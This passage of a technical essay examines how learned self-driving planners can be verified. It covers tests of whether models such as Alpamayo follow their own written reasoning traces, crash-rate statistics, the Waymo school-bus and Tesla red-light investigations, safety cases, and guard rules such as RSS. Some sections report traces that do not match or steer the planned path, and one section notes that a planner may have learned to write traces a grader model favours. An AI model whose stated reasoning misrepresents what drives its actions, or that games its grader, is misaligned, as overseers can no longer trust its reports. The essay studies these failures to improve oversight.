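sideways distance = (distance travelled)² / (2R)

At 15 metres per second, a car travels 96 metres during Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the curve alone moves it 4.6 metres to the side. Many of Alpamayo's sideways moves may be much smaller. Its training data includes the in-lane nudge as a standard manoeuvre, which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as a temporary offset that doesn't cross a lane line. If the car nudges half a metre to the right on a gentle left-hand bend, its path still ends on the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction. The car may also have returned to the middle of the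 lane by the end of the plan.

The measured distances are consistent with this explanation. AutoVLA's typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that most of these moves were turns or lane changes. Alpamayo-1.5's were one centimetre apart, as expected if the road's shape mattered more than the nudges. But a planner that ignored its own text would produce the same result.

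Other evidence suggests that the problem with bends is real. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's traces by hand and judged 100 of them reliable. In 74 of those, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. They also tested whether four language models could find the mismatches. Given only the path's coordinates, the models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62, where 1 means no missed mismatches and no false alarms. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82.

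The 74 per cent is not directly comparable with 71 out of 155, because it includes easier manoeuvres such as keeping to the lane and leaves out unreliable traces. Bends and small nudges probably account for some of the gap between Alpamayo and AutoVLA, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could use the edited traces to find out, by changing "left" to "right" in the same scene and checking whether the path shifts to the right. The bend is the same in both runs, so it could not explain a difference between them. The averages Manalu and colleagues report are distances, which do not show the direction of the shift.

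### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which parts of a scene affect the car. When a car is driving through a green light, for example, the light affects it now, a pedestrian beside the crossing would affect it if they stepped out, and a car parked at the roadside is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, based on recorded driving from nuScenes.

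Ten of the 13 models tested were built for driving. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family on which NVIDIA built Alpamayo, scored highest, at 70.6 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, below the 45.8 per cent that random guessing would score, though the benchmark also marks answers wrong if its software can't parse them.

Models that answered the questions well did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, at 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether text steers the path within any one of them, because a planner could write mistaken traces and still follow them exactly.

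The benchmark also tests how models plan for a hypothetical change, such as the green light being red. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8 per cent of cases and stayed essentially the same in 34 per cent. But the images still showed the original scene, so a planner that relies on its cameras would do badly on this test.

Chembu and colleagues tested the trace itself in a single scene, where a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the trace with five others: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. Alpamayo-1.5's five paths stayed bunched together, even when the researchers masked the images and past motion. The path also barely changed when they removed the trace and kept the other inputs. They concluded that the trace is "functionally decorative".

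### Why the two studies disagree

Removing Alpamayo-1.5's trace had almost no effect in either study. A contradictory trace moved the path in Manalu and colleagues' test but not in Chembu and colleagues'.

The simplest explanation is the number of scenes. If contradicting the trace moves the path by six metres in one scene in ten and not at all in the others, the average shift is 0.6 metres, but a test of one scene will usually find no effect. The text may matter mainly when the images are ambiguous, and there is little ambiguity in an open junction with a green light.

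The inputs also differed. Manalu and colleagues used NVIDIA's own driving data, in the format Alpamayo was built for. The nuScenes frames in *CausalDriveBench* are half a second apart, whereas Alpamayo normally receives frames a tenth of a second apart. Chembu and colleagues judged the effect from plotted paths, on which a left turn would be easy to see but a shift of half a metre is easy to miss.

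The result with masked inputs is the hardest to explain. Without images or past motion, the trace was almost the only remaining information about the scene, yet "turn left" and "turn right" still produced the same path. Either text has no effect on the action expert, which contradicts the results from 349 events, or the inserted text never reached it. Researchers could check whether the text reached it by running the same insertion code on scenes where Manalu and colleagues found a large effect.

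A third study supports Manalu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues used a benchmark called VLADriveBench to alter traces in the CARLA simulator, and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions, while ORION's does not. On balance, the text probably has a real but limited influence on what Alpamayo 1.5 does. Song and colleagues' hypothesis that the trace is only a by-product of planning fits ORION better.

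### Training the text and the path to agree

One reply to these findings is that developers can train for faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues divided each trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre. A second model, the critic, estimated the probability that each of five links was consistent, including whether the images supported the description and whether the path carried out the manoeuvre. The planner's reward combined this with path accuracy:

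reward = −ADE + Σ log(critic's probability that a link is consistent)

A further term, with equal weight, rewarded traces that followed the required format. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the results were:

| Training | ADE | Traces consistent on all five links |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| + reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| + rewards for path accuracy and the critic's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

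The critic's reward made traces much more consistent, with a small loss of accuracy. However, Google's Gemini both produced the labels used to train the critic and graded the final traces, so the planner may partly have learned to produce traces that Gemini grades highly. Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of four people on 100 traces and found reasonable agreement.

They also acknowledge that a planner could pass all five checks while computing its path without using the text. A stricter test would replace "keep lane" with "turn right" and require the car to turn right, but they considered it impractical to train on this test directly.

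They hoped that more faithful planners would handle rare dangers better, so they had Gemini paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner responded correctly in both text and path in 7.6 per cent of scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6 per cent. The difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three. In one scene, Alpamayo generated text about yielding to a cyclist, but its planned path had the car steer without slowing down.

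Rewarding agreement may also make a model worse at causal reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2 on the causal questions, the largest drop among the four driving models that Chembu and colleagues could compare with a related general-purpose model. OpenREAD, which was rewarded partly for answering driving questions correctly, lost only 2.3 points. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement with ordinary paths discourages correct reasoning about unusual situations. They did not retrain any model with a different reward to test this, and Alpamayo's training to write short explanations may have made it worse at answering questions in general.

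### Traces as a debugging aid

A trace can be useful to engineers even if it doesn't cause the path. Among the 100 reliable traces that Yu and colleagues identified, 26 did not match the path, and seven of those paths were unsafe. The other 74 traces matched, and two of their paths were unsafe. An alarm that flagged exactly these mismatches would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, with 19 false alarms. It would work even if separate computations produced the text and the path, because a disagreement would suggest that one was wrong.

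Yu and colleagues had first gone through the original 150 traces by hand and removed the third that were unreliable, which nobody can do in a moving car. Most of the removed traces cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reliability varied by manoeuvre, from 61 of 75 traces for lane keeping to 16 of 42 for lane changes. One person labelled most of the traces, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to everyday driving.

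A false trace can still help an engineer find a fault. If the trace cites a car ahead when that car is in another lane, the network may have misjudged the car's lane. The mistake may have affected only the trace, so the engineer should move or remove the car in the images and check whether the path changes.

### What a faithful trace would leave unknown

Suppose developers succeed, and a planner's path always follows from its text. Its output still depends on two steps:

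P(trace and path | scene) = P(trace | scene) × P(path | trace, scene)

Faithfulness tests examine the second step, from the trace to the path. If the planner has an objective, much of it may operate in the first step, where the network selects "stop behind the lorry" over "change lanes and overtake". The trace records that choice but not necessarily the rule that produced it.

Alpamayo's traces are particularly brief. The training labels contain at most one decision about speed and one about direction, along with the factors that led to them. A trace such as "nudge left to give the cyclist room" leaves out how small a gap the planner would have accepted and how much delay it would tolerate to avoid a small risk. An inspector would need to know those trade-offs to predict how the planner would drive in an unfamiliar situation.

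A faithful trace may also leave out a factor that made no difference on that occasion. "Stop because the lorry has stopped" may accurately explain one stop at a red light, but readers can't tell from it whether the planner would have stopped for the light alone.

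## What simulators, road miles and incidents can verify

Engineers can test whether a planner stops for a red light with no lorry in front, even if they don't understand how the planner works. They can drive it up to such a light in a simulator, or count how often it stops over millions of miles of real road. After an incident in traffic, investigators can work out what happened and check whether the developer's fix works. Companies and regulators rely mostly on this kind of evidence. They can use it to measure quite precisely how often a car crashes, but a crash rate is a weak guide to what the planner optimises for.

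### Recorded and reactive traffic

Simulated traffic can either react to the planner or repeat recorded movements. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an article by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares using recorded movements to stepping into a video replay.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored several planners on nuPlan, both against recorded paths and in the two kinds of simulation:

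| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network given the lane centre and ego status | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Simple car-following rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Rule-based planner that simulates its proposals | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The small network resembled the human driver most closely of the three planners, but it drove worst. In the last row, the human's replayed path loses 14 points when the traffic becomes reactive, because the simulated cars no longer move as the real ones did and the path cannot adjust to them. A low score can therefore come from the traffic model as well as from the planner.

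Plain displacement error predicts closed-loop driving poorly. In 2018 Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Newer open-loop scores do better. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues reported that their test with shifted camera views had an R² of 0.8 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier method. That still leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and a correlation across planners of mixed quality is little help in choosing between two good ones. The closed-loop scores also come from a simulator, and simulated results can depend on the setup. Changing only the simulated controller reversed the measured effect of Qwen-Drive's reinforcement learning.

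NVIDIA measures how long a planner can drive in reconstructed scenes without an at-fault incident in its closed-loop challenge. This resembles the statistics people use for real roads, but the result depends heavily on which scenes are in the set.

### Searching for failures

Most simulated driving, like most real driving, is uneventful, so engineers search for scenes that make the planner fail. They might describe a scene by when another car cuts in, its speed and the gap it leaves. A search program runs the planner in that scene, records the smallest distance between the two cars, then adjusts these values to reduce it and repeats the process until the cars crash.

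A crash found this way proves that the planner can fail but gives no idea how often it would. To get a rate, engineers weight each failure by how much more often the search produced that scene than real traffic does:

failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (scene's probability on the road / its probability in the search), over the failures in N runs

Suppose a very tight cut-in occurs in one real scene in 100,000 but in one simulated scene in ten. The simulation makes it 10,000 times more common, so each crash in such a scene gets a weight of 0.0001. If the planner crashes in 200 of 10,000 runs, all of them tight cut-ins, the estimated rate is two crashes per million real scenes. Sampling scenes at their natural frequency would take half a million runs to produce one crash on average. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained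 simulated drivers to provoke failures and used such weights to correct the estimated crash rate. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, which may be guesses for unusual scenes. In autumn 2026, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the hard shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A search would find this failure only if somebody had included rolling roadblocks among the possible scenes, and weighting it would require knowing how common they are.

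The search also finds only the kinds of fault it is set up to measure. A car that passes a stopped school bus at a safe distance from everyone has broken the law without a near miss, so a search for small gaps would miss it. To cover more kinds of fault, Waymo uses a separate network, the Critic, to look for unsafe, illegal and uncomfortable driving, both on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers can also search for scenes in which different candidate objectives would lead to different driving, but someone has to propose those objectives first.

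### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, and the crashes are independent. The probability of driving n miles without one is:

P(no crash in n miles) = e^(−r·n)

If a given rate would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, we can rule it out with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is where e^(−r·n) = 0.05, which gives r·n = ln 20, or almost exactly 3:

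highest rate compatible with no crashes ≈ 3/n

In July 2026 Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy told investors that robotaxis with early versions of FSD v15 had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities without a major incident (凤凰网, *【网通社快报】特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15*, 2026). By the statistical rule of three, which divides the miles by three, that record rules out only rates above about one major incident per 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

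Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, did the same calculation in 2016 for human crash rates in the United States:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

At the human rate, 380,000 miles would produce 0.72 reported crashes on average, so an ordinary driver would have about a 49 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Tesla's figure is therefore no evidence that the robotaxis are safer than people. The result also depends on what Tesla counts as major. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed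 in school zones*, reports that the evidence consists of three videos and four incidents, with no crashes. Even if all four incidents happened, Tesla could still report no major incidents.

Tesla's supervised miles are far more numerous. 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports company figures of more than 10 billion miles and one major crash per 5.3 million miles. That implies about 1,900 crashes, enough to keep the random error below 5 per cent. Critics of the comparison with human drivers object that people use FSD disproportionately on easy motorways, while the human figures include city streets, night driving and bad weather. A supervising driver also prevents some crashes that the planner would have caused. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete. Nobody can check Tesla's more recent claim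 that v15 has cut critical interventions by a factor of 25 because, as Nedelea points out, the company hasn't given the starting figure.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even without a death, this would fall short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. At human drivers' death rate, 200 million miles would produce 2.2 deaths on average, with an 11 per cent chance of none.

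Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same cities (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 99 per cent). The cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo now says its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The exact percentage is uncertain, but there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

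The crash rate is evidence about the whole service, however. Waymo's article describes a separate onboard safety system that checks every trajectory the main software proposes and can block it. The cars can also request advice from remote staff, and the company chooses where they drive. As with Motional's test car and the cyclist, such safeguards can hide a planner that often proposes bad paths. The rate at which Waymo's safety system blocks proposals would reveal more about the planner than the crash rate does.

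### What an update does to the count

All these calculations assume a constant rate, but developers replace the software every few weeks or months. After an update, the miles driven by the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two drive alike.

A software version can be replaced before it has driven many miles. Waymo deployed one release widely in mid-September 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November, about seven weeks later. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at roughly two million miles a week in October 2025, so this version covered perhaps 14 million miles. If it had driven them without a crash, we could have ruled out crash rates above one per 4.7 million miles. Waymo would have had to leave the software unchanged for more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles at that pace.

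Pooling data from several versions also makes a fault in the newest one harder to detect. If a new version has ten times the crash rate of the old one but accounts for 5 per cent of the miles, the combined rate rises by only 45 per cent.

Engineers can reuse some of the evidence from an old version by running the old and new versions on the same simulated scenes and examining those where the plans differ. If the plans differ in one scene in 1,000, the miles driven by the old version remain good evidence for the rest. This works only if the simulated scenes include those that the update affects. The September 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and this turned out to affect how it handled stopped school buses.

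### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in most of the United States have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for such a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. More cases followed, including one filmed in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no known trouble of this kind until the prediction method changed. With the new method, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car on to clear the road. This is about as close as a public document comes to describing a conflict between two aims in a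 driving system.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. When it announced the recall in December, it said the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

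Austin's school district had by then counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. It happened again on 12 January 2026, when another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop and then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

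The priority conflict in the recall report doesn't obviously explain this case. The car had stopped and signalled for help, and a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If the agent's answer caused the pass, even a perfect fix for the original fault would not have prevented it, and an outside observer who saw only the car's movements would have counted it as the same failure.

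On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The weekly rate could still have fallen, because the faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year has passed since, with perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there were 10 incidents before and 20 after, two-thirds came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell by about half. Even that would be a poor result for a fix that was supposed to remove the behaviour. The real numbers are unavailable because NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)).

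Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record and report the pass. A better figure would be the number of stopped school buses the cars have met. If they had no violations in 1,000 such encounters, the same bound as before would put the violation rate at no more than 3 in 1,000.

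### Fixes that restrict where the car goes

Waymo has dealt with other faults by keeping its cars away from the places where they occur. Earlier in 2026 it recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA recorded restricted freeway driving as the interim remedy while Waymo developed an update. By the autumn the cars were back on freeways. They had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It has now recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles but does not yet have a software fix.

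NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy for a fault that made cars drive into standing water. Restrictions like these protect people quickly and are probably the right first step for a company with an unexplained fault, but they do not change how the planner responds to a closed lane or a flood. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

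### Tesla and the red lights

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD's traffic violations in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, across an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main patterns, driving into a junction on red and moving into an oncoming lane. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD had entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases apparently after coming to a complete stop.

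Sina (新浪网) reports that investigators took those stops as a sign that the fault lay in the decision, not in detecting the light. NHTSA drew no such conclusion when it opened the case, and the inference is weak. A planner may detect a light as the car approaches and then lose track of it while waiting, or start responding to a green arrow for the next lane. Some drivers complained that FSD had failed to detect or display the signal's colour correctly, but the display doesn't settle the question either, because it may be wrong when the planner is right. Engineers with the camera recordings could learn more by rerunning the planner from just before the car moved off, changing one light or one neighbouring car at a time.

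Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue there, but Tesla has not publicly explained what it changed. If it corrected a map or added a rule for that junction, the planner may still run red lights at junctions with the same layout.

By December 2025 the count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media (Asianet Newsable). Some of the new reports may concern older incidents, so the rise doesn't prove that the behaviour became more common. In January Tesla asked for more time to count the incidents because a keyword search had left 8,313 records to review by hand, according to correspondence published by NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also asked for data from the 30 seconds before each violation, including any warning to the driver. In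 September 2026 the investigation was still at its preliminary stage, with no recall.

The same investigation now covers railway crossings. In August 2026 a driver said that FSD version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). It is unknown whether the reported failure has the same cause as the red-light cases.

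In a separate investigation into driving in glare, fog and dust, NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It reviewed them to judge whether Tesla's later update would have made a difference and, according to 新浪网, concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine.

### Testing whether a fix removed the cause

Rerunning the original incidents is a necessary check on a fix, but a planner can pass it by learning those incidents. To show that the cause is gone, engineers first need an explanation of it that predicts behaviour in other scenes. Waymo's explanation does this. If its cars drove past school buses because the software treated the cars as being in the way, making the obstruction seem worse in a simulator should make the old software move off sooner, and removing it should make the car wait.

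Engineers can then test the fix by keeping the new release but restoring the old order of priorities, and checking whether the car starts passing school buses again. If it doesn't, something else in the release was responsible for the improvement. This is a real possibility, since Waymo shipped other changes to school-bus behaviour at the same time.

An end-to-end network may have no such order to restore. Engineers usually fix a fault by adding scenes to the training data, which can change every parameter. To check whether adding school buses cured the fault, they could train a control network for just as long on the same number of extra scenes without school buses. If the control also stops passing buses, the added school buses did not cure the fault.

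The test scenes should include conflicts that nobody has reported. Waymo's description of its remedy is specific to school buses, so the same conflict might remain when a car meets a crossing guard or a fire engine. On the day of the closed-lane recall, Waymo also recalled its fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had already corrected. No public information links this fault to the one involving school buses, but tests that used only school buses could not have revealed a link. It would help if people outside the development team wrote some of the scenes before the fix and kept them secret until it was finished.

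Even then, the planner may have learned a narrower rule than intended. It might wait because of the flashing red lights, the extended stop arm or the stationary yellow bus. These cues nearly always occur together, so a planner that relies on any one of them could still wait correctly at 3,000 buses, enough to put its failure rate below one in 1,000. To find out which cue it uses, engineers would have to separate them, for instance with a bus whose stop arm has jammed.

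### Different objectives with the same record

A crash rate is an average over the conditions in which the car has driven:

crash rate = Σ (share of miles in condition c) × (crashes per mile in condition c)

The measured rate reflects only the conditions that occurred. If two objectives lead to the same driving in all of those conditions, the record is equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule, the record then does not change the odds between them, however many miles it contains.

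Objectives can be hard to tell apart even when the revealing scenes occur. One planner might obey red lights while another follows the car ahead. If the car ahead runs a red light once every 50,000 miles, each planner would meet about eight of these scenes in 380,000 miles. If crossing traffic makes it dangerous to follow in one such scene in 20, the second planner would be expected to crash 0.38 times, which gives it a 68 per cent chance of finishing with no crash from this cause. The eight recordings would expose it because they would show it driving through red lights, but the number of major incidents would most likely be the same for both planners.

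## Approving a planner whose objective is unknown

A regulator can approve a car without finding out whether its planner has learned to obey red lights or to follow the car ahead. The main rules for automated driving don't require developers to identify what a trained network optimises for. They focus on whether the car, its safeguards and the company that runs it are together safe enough for a stated use. Developers make their argument for safety in a safety case, which divides one broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each.

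### A safety case for a large planner

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 50 kilometres an hour, with a ten-billion-parameter network as the planner. Its top claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions. A much simplified case might support that claim as follows:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
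| The planner drives at least as safely as a careful, competent person | Simulated, track and road tests across the city's conditions | The tests leave out a condition that matters |
| A separate guard blocks dangerous paths | Tests in which engineers deliberately give the guard bad paths | The guard and the planner miss the same hazard |
| The car can stop safely after a fault | Tests with disabled sensors and computers | Stopping is itself dangerous, as on a railway crossing |
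| Each update is at least as safe as the version it replaces | Training records, and results for both versions on the same scenes | The update affects scenes outside the test set |
| The company finds and fixes new problems | Incident reports, near misses and the history of fixes | Nobody reports the fault |

The claim that the planner pursues the intended goal would support the claim about safe driving. The company can test only a sample of scenes, so it needs a reason to expect similar driving in the rest. If it could show that the planner stops because the light is red, tests at a few hundred junctions would be good evidence about thousands of others. But if the planner might be stopping for the lorry ahead, the same tests would be little evidence about junctions with no lorry.

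If the company has not established what the planner optimises for, it has to rely on the breadth of its tests, and even a small gap in them can hide a large risk. Suppose the tests cover the conditions in 99.9 per cent of the taxis' miles, and the taxis have one serious crash per million miles in those conditions. If they have one every thousand miles in the remaining 0.1 per cent, the overall crash rate is about twice the rate in the tested conditions.

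Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, where a diamond under a claim means nobody has developed the argument for it yet. A developer could include the claim about the planner's objective and put a diamond under it, so assessors would notice the gap. The rules also allow the developer to leave the claim out.

### The new UN rules

WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale, including the UK, Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that also includes the United States and China.

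On 30 July the United Nations (2026) was still circulating Regulation 185 as a draft, giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, later than Connected Automated Driving expected. The global regulation does not apply directly in any country, because each must put it through its own rule-making process (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

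Both texts require a driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase from the January draft quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers also need credible test environments and an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026). The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to a WP.29 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes UN vehicle documents. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the approach technology-neutral, so a huge network and a set of hand-written rules face the same requirements.

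The most detailed requirements concern coverage, meaning how completely the tests represent the conditions the car will meet. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes paragraphs that require manufacturers to explain how they chose their scenarios and to set coverage targets. These paragraphs count real-world driving alongside simulation and track tests, so they don't support Foretellix's claim that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

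Coverage depends on which conditions the engineers list and how they combine them. Suppose they list ten conditions, such as the weather and the colour of the light, with five possible values each. That gives nearly ten million combinations, but about 50 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values. To expose a planner that follows the car ahead, a scene must combine three values: a red light, a car ahead that runs it and an empty junction. A set of 50 scenes has only about a one in three chance of including a particular combination of three. The company could therefore report that it had covered every pair without having tested that scene.

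### Other standards and national rules

| Rule | Status | What it requires for a learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition published in 2023 | A safety case that covers training data and the ways learned components fail, with independent assessment |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | A search for situations in which a car causes harm although nothing has broken |
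| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, published in 2024, which is not yet a full ISO standard | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, with tests, monitoring and a supporting argument |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, which the government planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027 | Safe and legal driving to the standard of careful and competent people, with a company answerable for it |
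| US federal rules | No approval of planners before sale; NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance | Compliance with general vehicle standards, crash reporting and recalls for safety defects |
| Chinese rules | Recommended national standard from 2024; first pilot approvals of cars for conditional automation in December 2025 | Testing and a safety assessment, then use on approved roads |

None of these makes approval depend on explaining the network's objective. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as one of several properties, including robustness, that a developer may offer as evidence in a safety argument.

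ISO 21448 is the standard that comes closest to addressing planners with the wrong objective. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. A planner that follows another car through a red light may have no such fault, because every part is working as designed. ISO 21448 covers this case and requires engineers to look for the condition that triggers the hazard, here a car ahead that runs the light. But they can find and fix that hazard without establishing what the planner optimises for.

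In the United States, NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year. The proposed chapters include ones on safety cases and on obeying the laws of different states, according to NHTSA's presentation on GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company could deploy a planner without submitting a safety case to NHTSA, though states can set their own conditions.

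### An independent guard

A developer who can't explain a planner can still limit what it does by adding a guard, a simpler program that checks each trajectory the network proposes against fixed limits. The car follows the trajectory if it passes. Otherwise, the guard substitutes a fallback, such as braking in the lane. Engineers can read the guard's rules line by line, so they don't have to trust the network on anything the guard checks.

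The best-known set of rules for this purpose is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines a safe distance to the car in front by assuming the worst. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then begins to brake:

safe gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

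Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration. The rear car will brake at b_min or harder, and the front car will brake at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During its response time the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres, or just over two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

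| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m |
| Front car is actually travelling at 15 m/s | 54 m |

Following distance is a sensible quantity to guard. A European Commission paper on GlobalAutoRegs tested warning measures on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

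Choosing the parameters means trading safety against progress. If the cars are five metres long, a lane in which everyone keeps a gap of 43 metres carries about 1,500 cars an hour. With gaps of 24 metres it carries about 2,500. Somebody has to decide how hard the car can be relied on to brake in the wet. That decision is a written part of the car's objective, and the guard enforces it regardless of what the network has learned.

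### What a guard leaves open

RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility. It guarantees that a car that follows the rules won't cause a collision, provided the assumptions hold and the measurements are correct. An assumption fails if the car in front hits a wall, because it then stops faster than any brakes could stop it. If the guard measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is really 15, it will accept a gap 11 metres too short.

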